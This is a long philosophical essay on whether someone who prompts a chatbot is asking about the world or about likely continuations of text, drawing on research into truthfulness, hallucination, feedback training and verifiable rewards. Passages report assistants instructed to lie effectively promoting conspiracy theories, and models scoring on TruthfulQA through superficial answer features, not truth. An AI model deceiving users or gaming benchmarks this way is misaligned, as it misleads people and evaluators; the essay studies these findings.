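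Habgood-Coote thinks the default view describes only one kind of asking. In 1852 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, asked an audience in Rochester what the Fourth of July meant to the American slave, and then answered it himself. In 1900 David Hilbert put questions to a congress of mathematicians to set a research agenda, without expecting anyone in the room to know the answers. Habgood-Coote suggests instead that to ask a question is to propose a shared intention that the hearer, the speaker or both together will answer it. The aim is common knowledge, in which each of them knows the answer, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

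This view is harder to apply to a chatbot. A user who agrees with Shanahan that BOT has no intentions can hardly propose sincerely that BOT share an intention. We might then say that the user isn't asking BOT anything and is only using it to look something up. That would be a reason to stop using the word "ask", but it wouldn't support the idea that the user is asking about words, because a proposal to find out about words needs a partner just as much as a proposal to find out about the Moon.

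### The capital of Mali

Teachers' questions are another difficulty for the default view and a good test of Shanahan's claim. At the end of a geography lesson, a teacher who knows that the capital of Mali is Bamako asks the class, "What is the capital of Mali?" If the pupils reply, "We don't know, Miss. What is the capital of Mali?", they are admitting defeat, not accusing her of pretending to be ignorant. When a pupil gets it right, she says "good!" rather than the "oh!" of someone who has just learned something.

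Searle called this an exam question, as opposed to a real one. Habgood-Coote finds a way to rescue the default view with this distinction. Perhaps the teacher is really asking who knows what the capital of Mali is. She doesn't know who does, and she wants to find out. But a pupil could fully answer that question by saying "yes" or "I do", without mentioning Bamako, and a teacher who got this reply would ask again.

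People who ask "Do you know what time it is?" expect to hear the time, so a proper reply can go beyond the literal question. A defender might cite this example, but it counts against the rescue. We say the speaker was asking the time because the time is what the hearer has to supply. By the same standard, the teacher is asking for the capital of Mali, and her wish to find out what her pupils know is her reason for asking.

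The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Searle's distinction in a way that avoids the problem. Someone who asks a real question is requesting information, while someone who asks an exam question is requesting a display of knowledge. On this description, the teacher's purpose is unusual, but she is asking the ordinary question about Mali.

Like the failed rescue, Shanahan's claim replaces the question in the speaker's words with a different one, so we can test it in the same way. A full answer to the continuation question would be a statement about words, such as that "Neil Armstrong" is the most likely continuation, with a probability of about 0.61. A user who typed the Moon question and got back a list of words and probabilities would be in the same position as the teacher whose pupil says "yes".

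Shanahan's developer, who tries out the sentence about Frodo, is more like the teacher, because the developer knows how Tolkien's story ends and wants to learn something about the model. The reply to look for is still "the Shire". Researchers who want to ask a model the continuation question itself have to spell it out, as *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) did with prompts that asked which word was most likely to come next in a sentence.

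### A sample is not a report

An obvious objection to this test is that a person asked which words are most likely to come next can say "Neil Armstrong". That is a good short answer, and Shanahan himself calls it a good reply to the continuation question.

Theorists disagree about whether a bare name can be an answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most would deny that "Jimmy Carter" is an answer to "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?", because an answer has to be true or false. Pavel Tichý held that only the name is an answer. On either view, hearers understand a bare name in light of the question they asked. "Neil Armstrong" could be short for a claim about a man or a claim about two words, and the text would be the same. So the objection is right that we can't tell from this one reply which question it answers.

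Suppose again that the model gives "Neil" a probability of 0.62 and "Buzz" a probability of 0.03. If the software samples at temperature 1, about three replies in a hundred will begin with "Buzz". "Buzz" is a false answer to the question of which word is likeliest, but the software hasn't malfunctioned, since correct sampling produces "Buzz" about that often. Similarly, someone who draws a green marble from a bag of mostly red ones hasn't made a false statement about the bag.

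"Neil Armstrong" is therefore a sample from the distribution, not a report on it. To estimate the distribution from samples, somebody has to collect many of them and count. In 1,000 runs, 620 replies should begin with "Neil", give or take about 15, and that count would be much better evidence of the model's probability than a single reply.

Shanahan's example of the invented politician Boris Frump shows the difference. Before post-training, the prompt "Boris Frump is a" might have two equally probable continuations, a compliment and a crude insult, and a dialogue system would pick one arbitrarily. The correct answer to the continuation question is that the two are tied, but someone who sees only the compliment can't tell that the insult was just as likely. Shanahan uses the example to argue that we aren't asking for the model's opinion of Frump. He is right that one arbitrary draw would be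 a poor guide to an opinion, but it is an equally poor guide to the statistics.

Shanahan's case is strongest at a temperature of zero, when the software always picks the most likely token. Anyone who knows the setting can then infer from the reply that "Neil" ranked first. But they don't learn how likely it was or which token ranked second, and the reply as a whole may not be the most likely one.

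The list of probabilities that the bare model computes before sampling comes much closer to a full answer, at least if the question is about the model's own statistics. Shanahan later separated the bare model from the loop that samples from it, but in the original paper he wrote that we can ask models questions because we can sample from them. Sampling, however, discards most of what an answer to the continuation question would contain.

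### Is "asking" just a figure of speech here?

Shanahan could reply that this takes the word "asking" too seriously. We talk about asking a calculator for a square root without supposing that it has received a request. Perhaps "we are really asking which words are likely to follow" is only a vivid way to say that we are running a function on an input and getting back probabilities for words. This would fit his explanation that what a model "really" does is carry out its well-defined mathematical function. It would also fit his tolerance of talk about what phones think, as long as everyone knows it is shorthand.

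Read this way, the positive half of his claim is true, but the negative half is a problem. There he says that we are not really asking who was the first person to walk on the Moon. If "asking" is literal there, he has changed the word's meaning between the two halves, and our running a certain function doesn't count against our having literally asked about the Moon. If it is figurative in both halves, he is denying only that the model computes a function from events on the Moon to names. That may be worth telling people who imagine that a chatbot looks up each reply in a table of checked facts. But it describes the program, and a user can accept it and still ask about the Moon.

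The figurative reading also fits badly with his wanting to discuss how we use words. Habgood-Coote suggests testing what a speaker has done by seeing how we would most naturally report it. "The teacher asked what the capital of Mali is" and "Tom asked the chatbot who first walked on the Moon" both sound right. If we reported instead that Tom had asked which words tend to follow a certain phrase, our listeners would think he was asking about language, as a linguist might.

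### User, program and output

When people argue about what is being asked of a model, they may have in mind what the user means, what the program computes, or which question the output tracks.

What the user means depends on what they want to find out and on whether they can expect their words to get it across. The words alone often settle very little. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How to Do Things with Prompts*, compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to share. They classed 98% as directives, which are attempts to get the hearer to do something, including both questions and requests. That figure isn't very informative, because they regard every prompt as designed to get a response, except for things like greetings and thanks.

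The biggest shift between 2023 and 2025, of 14.9 percentage points, was from prompts that name the requested action to prompts that leave it implied. A user may write "Here's the song" instead of "Translate the song", or just paste in the lyrics. Šekrst and Karlić infer that people have come to rely on the system to work out what they want. Part of the shift may be because the 2025 sample contained more prompts from the middle of a conversation (583, against 538 in 2023), where earlier messages can supply the missing instruction.

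When a user pastes in song lyrics, their question can be very different from the continuation question, which asks what words are likely to come next. The continuation question is definite, and in most documents the answer would be the next verse. The user may want a translation, an explanation or the name of the singer, and only the context can show which.

Other researchers also start from what the user is trying to do. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) sorts prompts by what they imply: a request for information, a request for guidance or an expression of feeling. A statement of confusion can therefore count as a question. *The meaning of prompts and the prompts of meaning* (2025) treats a prompt as a sign of the user's intention, and says users judge the response against their original goal. Both works assume that prompting is a kind of communication, so they can't prove this to a sceptic.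 But users apply the same standard when they complain that a chatbot has misunderstood them.

The program computes the same probabilities from the same tokens, whether a curious child or a linguist typed them. If Shanahan's claim is about what the program computes, it is true, subject to Grzankowski and colleagues' point that the computation can be described at several levels. His argument goes wrong when it moves from what the program computes to what we are asking.

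The remaining sense concerns which facts affect the output. When the thermometer is in direct sunlight, the user wants to know the air temperature. The thermometer displays the height of its mercury, which depends on the temperature of the glass bulb, and the sun has made the bulb hotter than the air.

A bare model's replies track events on the Moon only through what people write about them. If nearly everyone had written "Buzz Aldrin" even though Armstrong was first, the user would have asked about the Moon and probably received a false answer. The hard cases are when most documents repeat a popular mistake and a few give good evidence against it. A model could follow the common wording or the evidence, and its reply would track a different question in each case, even though the user had asked the same one.

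## Where do the likely continuation and the correct answer come apart?

"Neil Armstrong" is a good reply to both the Moon question and the continuation question, so it doesn't show which of the two a model's output tracks. Cases where likely words and right answers differ are better evidence. They can differ because the right answer has many wordings, because many people believe something false, because the question is itself about likely words, or because the answer is a fact that follows no pattern.

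### One answer, many wordings

Suppose someone asks a base model for the most populous nation in North America, and the model gives these probabilities to complete replies (the figures are invented):

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| Mexico | 0.25 |
| United States | 0.22 |
| USA | 0.18 |
| The United States of America | 0.15 |
| other correct wordings | 0.10 |
| other wrong replies | 0.10 |

The correct wordings have a total probability of 0.65, but the most likely single reply is "Mexico", which is the wrong answer to the question about North America. If the software samples, about two replies in three will be right. If it always picks the most likely reply, every reply will be wrong, even though "Mexico" correctly answers the question of which continuation is most likely.

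Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. A model's total probability is fixed, so different ways of saying the same thing compete for it. The paper is mainly about multiple-choice tests, in which researchers often took the most probable listed option as the model's choice. One question asks what a man should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but it loses probability to "bathtub", which isn't on the list. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 correctly ranked "USA" above "Canada", but it ranked "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

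To correct for this, Holtzman and colleagues divide the probability of each option by the probability it would have had without the question:

score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | domain)

The "domain" is a short piece of text that calls for the right kind of answer but doesn't ask anything in particular. For the test with the whirlpool bath, it was "? the answer is:". The score is the factor by which the question raises the probability of the answer. Some invented numbers show how this can reverse a ranking:

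| Option | Probability given the question | Probability given the domain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. of A. | 0.0004 | 0.000002 | 200 |
| Canada | 0.02 | 0.004 | 5 |

After the question, "Canada" is fifty times as likely as "U.S. of A." But "Canada" is a common word that would be fairly likely even without the question, whereas the question makes "U.S. of A." 200 times more likely.

By Bayes' rule, ranking options by this score is the same as ranking them by how likely each one makes the question. Holtzman and colleagues used this to test their diagnosis on puzzles about causes, such as whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 a.m. They reversed the puzzles and measured how likely each option made the same opening words. Because the scored string was then the same for every option, different wordings couldn't compete for probability, and all the scoring methods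 did well.

With the largest GPT-3, the corrected score raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on the common-sense test and from 33.2% to 58.0% on a set of science questions. But on an easier set of science questions, it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%.

These results show that a base model's probabilities can contain more information about the right answer than a simple ranking reveals. But the corrected score still depends on what people write. If people often mention seven years of bad luck after mentioning a broken mirror, a question about broken mirrors will make those words much more likely, and that answer will get a high score.

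An assistant usually writes its own reply, so it can use any correct wording. But a program that marks replies against a fixed list of answers will count a correct reply as a mistake if its wording isn't on the list.

### Popular falsehoods

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) looked for questions on which imitating people leads to false answers. They distinguished two reasons why a model might say something false. The first is that it has learned a task poorly. When they asked GPT-3 for 1241 × 123, it replied 14812 (the product is 152,643). People don't commonly write this, so the error shows that the model had not learned multiplication well. The second is that the model has learned its training text well and the text contains the falsehood. They called errors of this second kind imitative falsehoods.

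Their test has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. They first wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on the largest GPT-3, and threw out those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380 without trying them on the model.

The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged helpful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions. A person with internet access was truthful on 94% of a sample of 250. Larger models were generally less truthful. In one family, the largest was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", a larger one answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

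The comparison is a little unfair to large models. Lin and colleagues selected many of the questions because the largest GPT-3 got them wrong. They also counted any reply that avoided a false statement as truthful, including "No comment", so a small model could score well by giving uninformative replies. But the trend also appeared in model families they had not used to select questions. And when they kept the form of the questions but removed the misconceptions, larger models did better than smaller ones. The larger models had therefore probably learned more of what people say, including the false parts.

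These early models often followed the common wording where it conflicted with the truth. But changing the prompt changed how truthful GPT-3 was, even with the same parameters. People write different things about mirrors when they are writing about superstition than when they are writing about glass. A base model answers according to the kind of document it seems to be in, and some kinds of document are more reliable than others.

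Larger models no longer do worse. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) introduced a version of the test that offers one true and one false answer to each question, and found that the highest scorers were now often the most capable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reported that current models were close to the human baseline on this version.

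The high scores are harder to interpret. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without using the questions. Evans and colleagues replaced that version because of this flaw, but the new one has a similar flaw. Namjoo and colleagues trained a classifier on six superficial features of the answers, such as their length and the number of negative words. Without using the questions, it identified the true answers with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

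Negative words were the most useful clue, which makes sense because the true answer to a question about a myth is often that nothing happens or that there is no evidence. A model can therefore score well by preferring answers that sound like someone correcting a myth, without tracking either the popular belief or the truth. To test this, Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 new pairs in which the false answer sounded like a correction and the true one was a plain assertion. A classifier that used only the six features got every pair wrong. Several classifiers built on language models also did worse than chance on the new pairs after training on the full test, but improved after training on a version with the most revealing pairs removed.

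Results on particular subjects are mixed. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) tested chatbots on myths about autism and found error rates of 41.6% for GPT-4, 44.1% for Claude and 48.7% for Gemini, all higher than the average for human participants. The chatbots did better on myths that scientific writing has widely debunked, such as the idea that screen use causes autism. We would expect this if their answers depend on whether people have written down the correction. But the result is weak evidence about the assistants of late 2026, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and about a fifth of the human participants were close to someone with autism, which may have helped them.

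An assistant that gives the true answer by default can often still produce the false one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told several assistants to argue for or against conspiracy theories and allowed them to lie. The assistants could raise people's belief as well as lower it. An instruction to provide only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting the theories, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them.

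So training on feedback has shifted these assistants' default replies but hasn't simply erased the falsehoods they learned from text, and instructions can shift the replies again. If someone asks an assistant what happens when you break a mirror, and it says that nothing happens except broken glass, that true reply may now also be the most likely continuation of a conversation with this assistant. That doesn't make it the most likely continuation in public writing.

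### Asking a model which word is likely

People can also explicitly ask a model how a text is likely to continue. If the model's replies simply reflected its probabilities, it should answer this question best. Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy tested this in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*.

In their simplest experiment, they gave a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large", and measured the probability of the actual last word, "wings". They then asked the model which word was most likely to come next, and measured the probability of "wings" as its reply. They tested three versions of this request on 384 simple factual sentences and 222 items from news articles published after the models were trained.

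In one of three other experiments, the model had to choose between a plausible ending and an odd one for each of 395 sentences, such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". The other two used 735 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The model judged each sentence separately in one experiment and chose the better sentence of each pair in the other. In all three, Hu and Levy compared the model's stated choice with the choice that its probabilities implied.

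Asking the model and measuring its probabilities gave different results for all six models tested, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families. The two methods agreed less as the task moved further from predicting the next word. Measured probabilities usually gave better results, but in a small trial with pairs of Chinese sentences, GPT-3.5 was right 80% of the time when asked and 60% of the time by its probabilities.

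Hu and Levy's first experiment sets a questionable standard. They say that a model that did the task perfectly would assign the same probabilities whether it was continuing the sentence or answering the question about it. But if "wings" is the most likely next word, with a probability of 0.62, a model that reported this perfectly would name "wings" every time, while sampling the next word would produce it 62% of the time. The experiments with pairs avoid this problem because they can check whether the model's stated choice matches the word or sentence with the higher probability.

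Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, repeated the comparison on 21 newer open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They tested grammar with 1,048 pairs of sentences. Both methods were now quite accurate, and models with at least 70 billion parameters did better when asked than when judged by their probabilities.

The methods still often disagreed about particular pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only about 0.25. On pairs the models disagreed on, the correlation between the strength of a model's stated preference and the strength of the preference in its probabilities never exceeded 0.25.

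They also tested whether a model has special access to its own probabilities. If it does, its answers should predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of a nearly identical model, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point. They found no such advantage in either of their experiments, one on grammar and one on predicting words. Other models might still have special access, and they couldn't test most commercial assistants because the companies don't reveal the necessary probabilities.

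*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) found a larger advantage for asking. It tested 17 models on emphasis. If someone asks who Phil gave a book to, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good reply and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is an odd one. All 17 models gave the better sentence a higher probability more often than chance. Small models did worse when asked to choose than when their probabilities were compared, but some larger ones did much better. Asking Gemma 4 31B gave the best result, 95.3%.

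Pasternak suggests that models rarely write words in capitals or bold type without a reason, so both sentences have low probabilities and comparing them gives a noisy result. Those low probabilities don't matter when the model reads the sentences and chooses A or B. To test this, he replaced the usual emphasis with random strings of symbols, which models would be even less likely to write. As he predicted, accuracy fell more when he compared probabilities than when the model chose between A and B.

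These experiments count against the idea that a model's reply to a question is a report on likely words. Even when the question is about likely words or good sentences, the reply can differ from what the model's probabilities imply, and in large models it can be more accurate. Shanahan could correctly point out that the model is still continuing text, because "A" is a likely continuation of the longer text that contains the question. But that continuation is also an answer to a question about the shorter text, and the answer can be right or wrong.

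Size seems to matter more here than whether a model is a base model or an assistant. Song and colleagues tested both base models and models with further training, and found low agreement across the whole group. Pasternak tested only models further trained to follow instructions, and the small ones still did badly when asked.

### Facts with no pattern

A model can sometimes work out an answer it has never seen, such as the product of two numbers, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday. When the computer scientist Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

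Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training on text makes a base model produce such errors even if every statement in the text is true. They compare writing a statement with an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Suppose half the items in a test are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are drawn at random from E, the set of plausible errors. Any language model can take this test if we count it as judging a statement valid whenever it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set.

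Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The terms mean the following:

- err is how often the model produces an error when it writes a statement.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that it classifies wrongly ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
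- δ measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of real text that those statements make up.

The proof covers the two ways to fail the test. If the model accepts an error, it must have given that error a probability above 1/|E|, which adds to err. If it rejects valid statements, it must have given each of them a low probability. A calibrated model gives low-probability statements about as much total probability as they have in real text. The valid ones can take up at most |V|/|E| of this total, so the rest goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of item makes up half of the test.

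For one person's birthday, ignoring leap years, there are 1 valid date and 364 errors. If the training text doesn't mention the birthday, a sensible model might give every date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date. The rejections are correct for the errors and wrong for the true date, which makes err_iiv one half. Since no date is accepted, δ is 0. The bound is therefore 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, and the model gives a wrong date 364 times out of 365.

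A model could avoid these errors by always saying "I don't know". But if the text it learned from nearly always gives a date at this point, the model would be badly calibrated, and δ would be large. Kalai and colleagues show that δ should usually be small after training on text, because a model with a large δ could still lower its loss by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

To estimate how many birthdays in a collection the model will have to guess, they count those that appear exactly once in the training text. This follows Alan Turing's idea that if many items in a sample appear only once, there are probably many others that haven't appeared at all. So if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should give false answers on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The exact theorem subtracts corrections of about 2 percentage points for 100 million training examples and 12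 for a million, plus δ. Einstein's birthday isn't a problem, because many texts mention it.

The birthday case also shows the difference between the two versions of Shanahan's continuation question. No date is a better answer than any other if the question is what is likely according to the model's own statistics, but if it is what is likely in public text, the right answer may be the true date, which an obituary could have printed. In that case, a model that invents a date has learned from the text that a date belongs there, but has failed to answer both the factual question and the question about public text.

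These errors come from fitting the distribution of text, whether or not the model predicts one token at a time. Kalai and colleagues remark that, if we ignore computation, the autocomplete view of language models matters no more than the fact that people say one word at a time. But computation can't always be ignored, as in the example of the prime factors.

### Why assistants guess

The bound doesn't mean every language model must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". It would make no errors but would be a poor model of ordinary text. Post-training can move an assistant towards this behaviour, since the assistant no longer has to match the text. Kalai and colleagues cite results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement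 learning and less so afterwards.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the survival of hallucinations partly to how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a mistake or "I don't know". Guessing a birthday then has an expected score of 1/365, while admitting ignorance scores zero. Of the ten popular tests the paper reviews, nine give no credit for admitting ignorance and one gives partial credit. If developers choose and train models to do well on such tests, they will favour models that guess. A search tool helps when it finds the answer, but when it doesn't, the scoring still rewards a guess.

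Their remedy is to tell the model how confident it should be before answering, and to set the penalty to match. If the required confidence is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that has probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above 0 only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points, and a guess at a birthday has an expected score of about −9.

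This is a convincing account of what the scoring rewards. It is less clear how much of current assistants' guessing comes from such tests, since the proof concerns the best strategy under a scoring rule and doesn't measure the rule's effect on training. A model also needs an internal signal or a separate check that indicates when it is likely to be wrong.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried to improve this ability in Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, with no search tool and with extended reasoning turned off. They used a rescaled version of the same scoring rule, with required confidence levels of 65% and 85%. As a baseline, they asked the model whether its proposed answer was true and withheld the answer if its adjusted confidence was too low. They then trained a separate selector to decide whether to withhold the answer,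 using 8,000 proposed answers that a program had marked right or wrong.

On 2,000 trivia questions, averaged over the two confidence levels, the results were:

| | Baseline | Trained selector |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 20.2% | 30.9% |
| Errors among the answers given | 23.0% | 14.5% |

Out of every 100 questions, the system with the selector therefore answered about 26 correctly instead of 16, with between 4 and 5 mistakes in both cases. Some of the mistakes may have been correct answers in unexpected words, because the marking program looked for an exact match. Human checks of some of the results supported the improvement.

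The selector did less well on 500 questions from a different source than its training questions. It still beat the baseline, but a system that answered "I don't know" to everything would have scored higher. Terven and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the answering model and found no consistent gain. Their results come from one model of modest size, so they don't show how often or how appropriately the leading assistants abstain.

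"I don't know" is a useful reply to a question about a birthday only if the model gives it when it would otherwise be wrong, which is what the scoring rule rewards. A model could also learn to produce the phrase out of habit, since it has a probability like any other text. A base model learns to say "I don't know" about as often as people write it in similar places, which depends on what the writers knew. An assistant trained under such a rule would have to say it based on which questions the assistant can answer correctly.

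## Does training on feedback change what the model is being asked?

Much of post-training aims to make an assistant's replies depend on something besides how often people write them, and rewarding "I don't know" is one way to do this. If a developer has spent months training a model to give good answers, it seems odd to insist that someone who types the Moon question is still only asking for likely words.

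Shanahan anticipates this objection and replies that a model trained on feedback still represents the distribution of tokens in human language, only "slightly skewed". In his example of the invented politician Boris Frump, the base model was likely to produce either a compliment or a crude insult. If the developer tells paid raters to favour politically neutral replies, the trained model will instead write something like "a well-known politician". Shanahan therefore amends the question: which words that users and raters would most approve of are most likely to follow?

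This question combines two standards, likelihood and approval, that can conflict. Raters may like a rare reply best and dislike the most common one. Which reply best answers the question depends on how much likelihood the training gives up for a given gain in approval.

### How feedback changes the probabilities

In a common method, raters compare pairs of replies, and a second neural network learns from their choices to give any reply a score, called its reward. The training program then adjusts the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from the model it started with. For each prompt, it tries to maximise

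average reward − β × D(p_new ‖ p_base)

Here p_base gives the probabilities before feedback and p_new the probabilities after it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(p_new/p_base) over the new model's replies. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as their probabilities become more different. β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence.

If the network could represent any distribution, and training found the best one, the result would be

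p_new(reply) = p_base(reply) × exp(reward/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call this ideal distribution p\* and solve its formula for the reward, which gives reward = β log(p\*/p_base) + β log Z. Putting that into the objective turns it into β log Z − β × D(p_new ‖ p\*). Only the second term depends on the new model, and the smallest penalty it can impose is zero, when p_new equals p\*.

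Suppose that the base model gives the compliment and the insult probabilities of 0.45 each and the neutral phrase 0.10. The neutral phrase earns a reward of 1, the others earn 0, and β is 0.25. The factor exp(1/0.25) is about 54.6, so the probabilities change as follows:

| Reply | Before | Reward | Before × exp(reward/β) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| compliment | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| insult | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
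| "well-known politician" | 0.10 | 1 | 5.46 | 0.86 |

The neutral phrase's probability stays below 1 because a model that always gave the phrase would score lower than the distribution in the table. Its average reward would be 1, but a penalty of about 0.58 would reduce its total to 0.42. The distribution in the table scores 0.46.

Part of this supports Shanahan. The formula multiplies probabilities that came from text, so replies with equal rewards keep their original proportions, and the compliment and the insult are still tied. If every reply to a prompt earned the same reward, feedback wouldn't change the probabilities for that prompt.

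But Frump changed more than slightly. The neutral phrase, which had been the least likely of the three replies, is now about twelve times as likely as either of the others. The size of the change depends on β. At β = 1, the neutral phrase rises only to 0.23 and is still the least likely. It becomes the most likely once β falls below about 0.66, and at β = 0.1 its probability is above 0.999.

Shanahan also suggests thinking of the trained model as a base model whose training text included extra documents written by raters or users. If 100 public documents contain the opening "Boris Frump is a", in the proportions above, the raters would have to add about 536 neutral ones to reach 0.86. Shanahan says that the extra texts would have to dominate the less favoured ones. But if the raters' documents outnumber everyone else's by more than five to one, the text about Frump is no longer much like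 the "vast public corpus" in his original question.

Calling the result a reweighted text distribution is correct, but the description would fit practically any model that feedback could produce. For any new distribution over the same replies, setting the reward for each reply to β log(p_new/p_base) makes the formula produce exactly that distribution. A base model gives nearly every string of tokens at least a tiny probability, so even a system that almost always told the truth would count as a reweighted model of human text. We therefore can't tell from the description whether the replies follow common wording or the facts.

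### What the raters go by

The rewards come from raters, and a rater who sees "Neil Armstrong" below the Moon question has to decide whether it is a good answer. They read the question as one about the Moon and, if they are careful, look up the answer. They don't consider how often people write "Neil Armstrong" after those words. So the phrase "words that raters would approve of" conceals the ordinary question, because raters need its answerhood conditions to judge the response. This is harder to see in the Frump example, because the prompt isn't a question and the raters' instructions are about tone.

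Raters make mistakes, and they may also reward a confident tone or flattery. If they believe that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, they will reward the model for saying so, and feedback will strengthen the popular falsehood. Facts about mirrors then affect the model's replies only through the raters, much as they affect a base model only through the people who wrote its training text. But unlike the author of an old web page, a rater can check the model's actual reply.

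Shanahan has a thought experiment that seems to make raters less important. He imagines training a model from scratch on human ratings alone, with an enormous number of raters and an enormous amount of time. At first the model produces random tokens. Occasionally a fragment such as "the cat" appears, the raters favour it, and the model produces it more often. Eventually the model writes whole sentences and can do roughly what a conventionally trained model can. Shanahan uses this to argue that the finished model matters more than the process that produced it.

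That is a fair reply to arguments that rely on training history alone, as the one about Play-Doh and changed functions partly does. But the imaginary raters recreate an ordinary language model only because they favour text that reads like ordinary language. If they had favoured only correct answers, the same process would have produced a different model. So the thought experiment doesn't settle what a model is like when it is rewarded for being right.

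### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, developers don't need raters. A program can score the model's output by comparing a sum with the known answer, running code against tests, or checking a formal proof line by line. Researchers call training on these scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

The question about the most populous nation in North America, to which "Mexico" was the most likely single reply, shows what this does to a distribution. Suppose a checking program gives 1 point to any correct wording and 0 to everything else:

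| Reply | Before | After, β = 0.25 | After, β close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| USA | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| The United States of America | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| other correct wordings | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Mexico | 0.25 | 0.007 | 0 |
| other wrong replies | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0 |

As β approaches zero, the formula gives the base model's distribution restricted to correct replies. The checking program determines which country the model names, but the wording still follows the statistics of human text, so "United States" remains more likely than "USA" by the same ratio as before.

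It is now unclear what "likely" means in the continuation question. If it means likely according to the trained model, then anything the model usually writes counts as likely, which doesn't explain why the model writes it. If it means likely in public text, then the trained model gives the wrong reply, since the example started from text in which "Mexico" was the most likely continuation.

Shanahan could reply that we are asking which words are likely in his augmented collection, which is the public corpus plus enough added text to account for the training. But the added text would consist of correct answers, so nobody could say which words were likely to follow a new problem of the same kind without working out the correct answer. Asking for the likely continuation would then be an indirect way of asking the original question.

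Real training falls short of the formula, partly because the program can reward only the replies that the model produces. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a thousand attempts will almost certainly all fail, leaving nothing to reinforce. Human text therefore matters more than the formula suggests, because what the model learned from it limits which rewards the model can earn. Success on easier problems may still help it solve harder ones. The training also doesn't guarantee correct answers to questions that no program has checked, and scoring "I don't know" as harshly as an error still encourages guessing.

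### A proof nobody had written

The right answer in the North American example was already in the training text, but research mathematics provides cases where it wasn't. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made a conjecture about two calculations on square tables of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with the rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables both are sums of many products, more than six billion for a table with 13 rows, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Mathematicians know fast ways to calculate the determinant. Valiant conjectured that there are none for the permanent, which specialists write as VP ≠ VNP.

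The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic released a proof of the conjecture on 23 November 2026 and OpenAI released another later that day. Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic credits its proof to an internal Claude model. According to the Computational Complexity blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n-by-n table takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) additions and multiplications, for some constant c > 0 and large enough n. With logarithms to base 2, n^k equals 2^(k log n), so this number eventually exceeds every polynomial in n.

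Until then, a likely completion of "Whether VP equals VNP is" would have been "an open problem". Many experts believed the conjecture that they are different, so text could supply that answer but not the proof.

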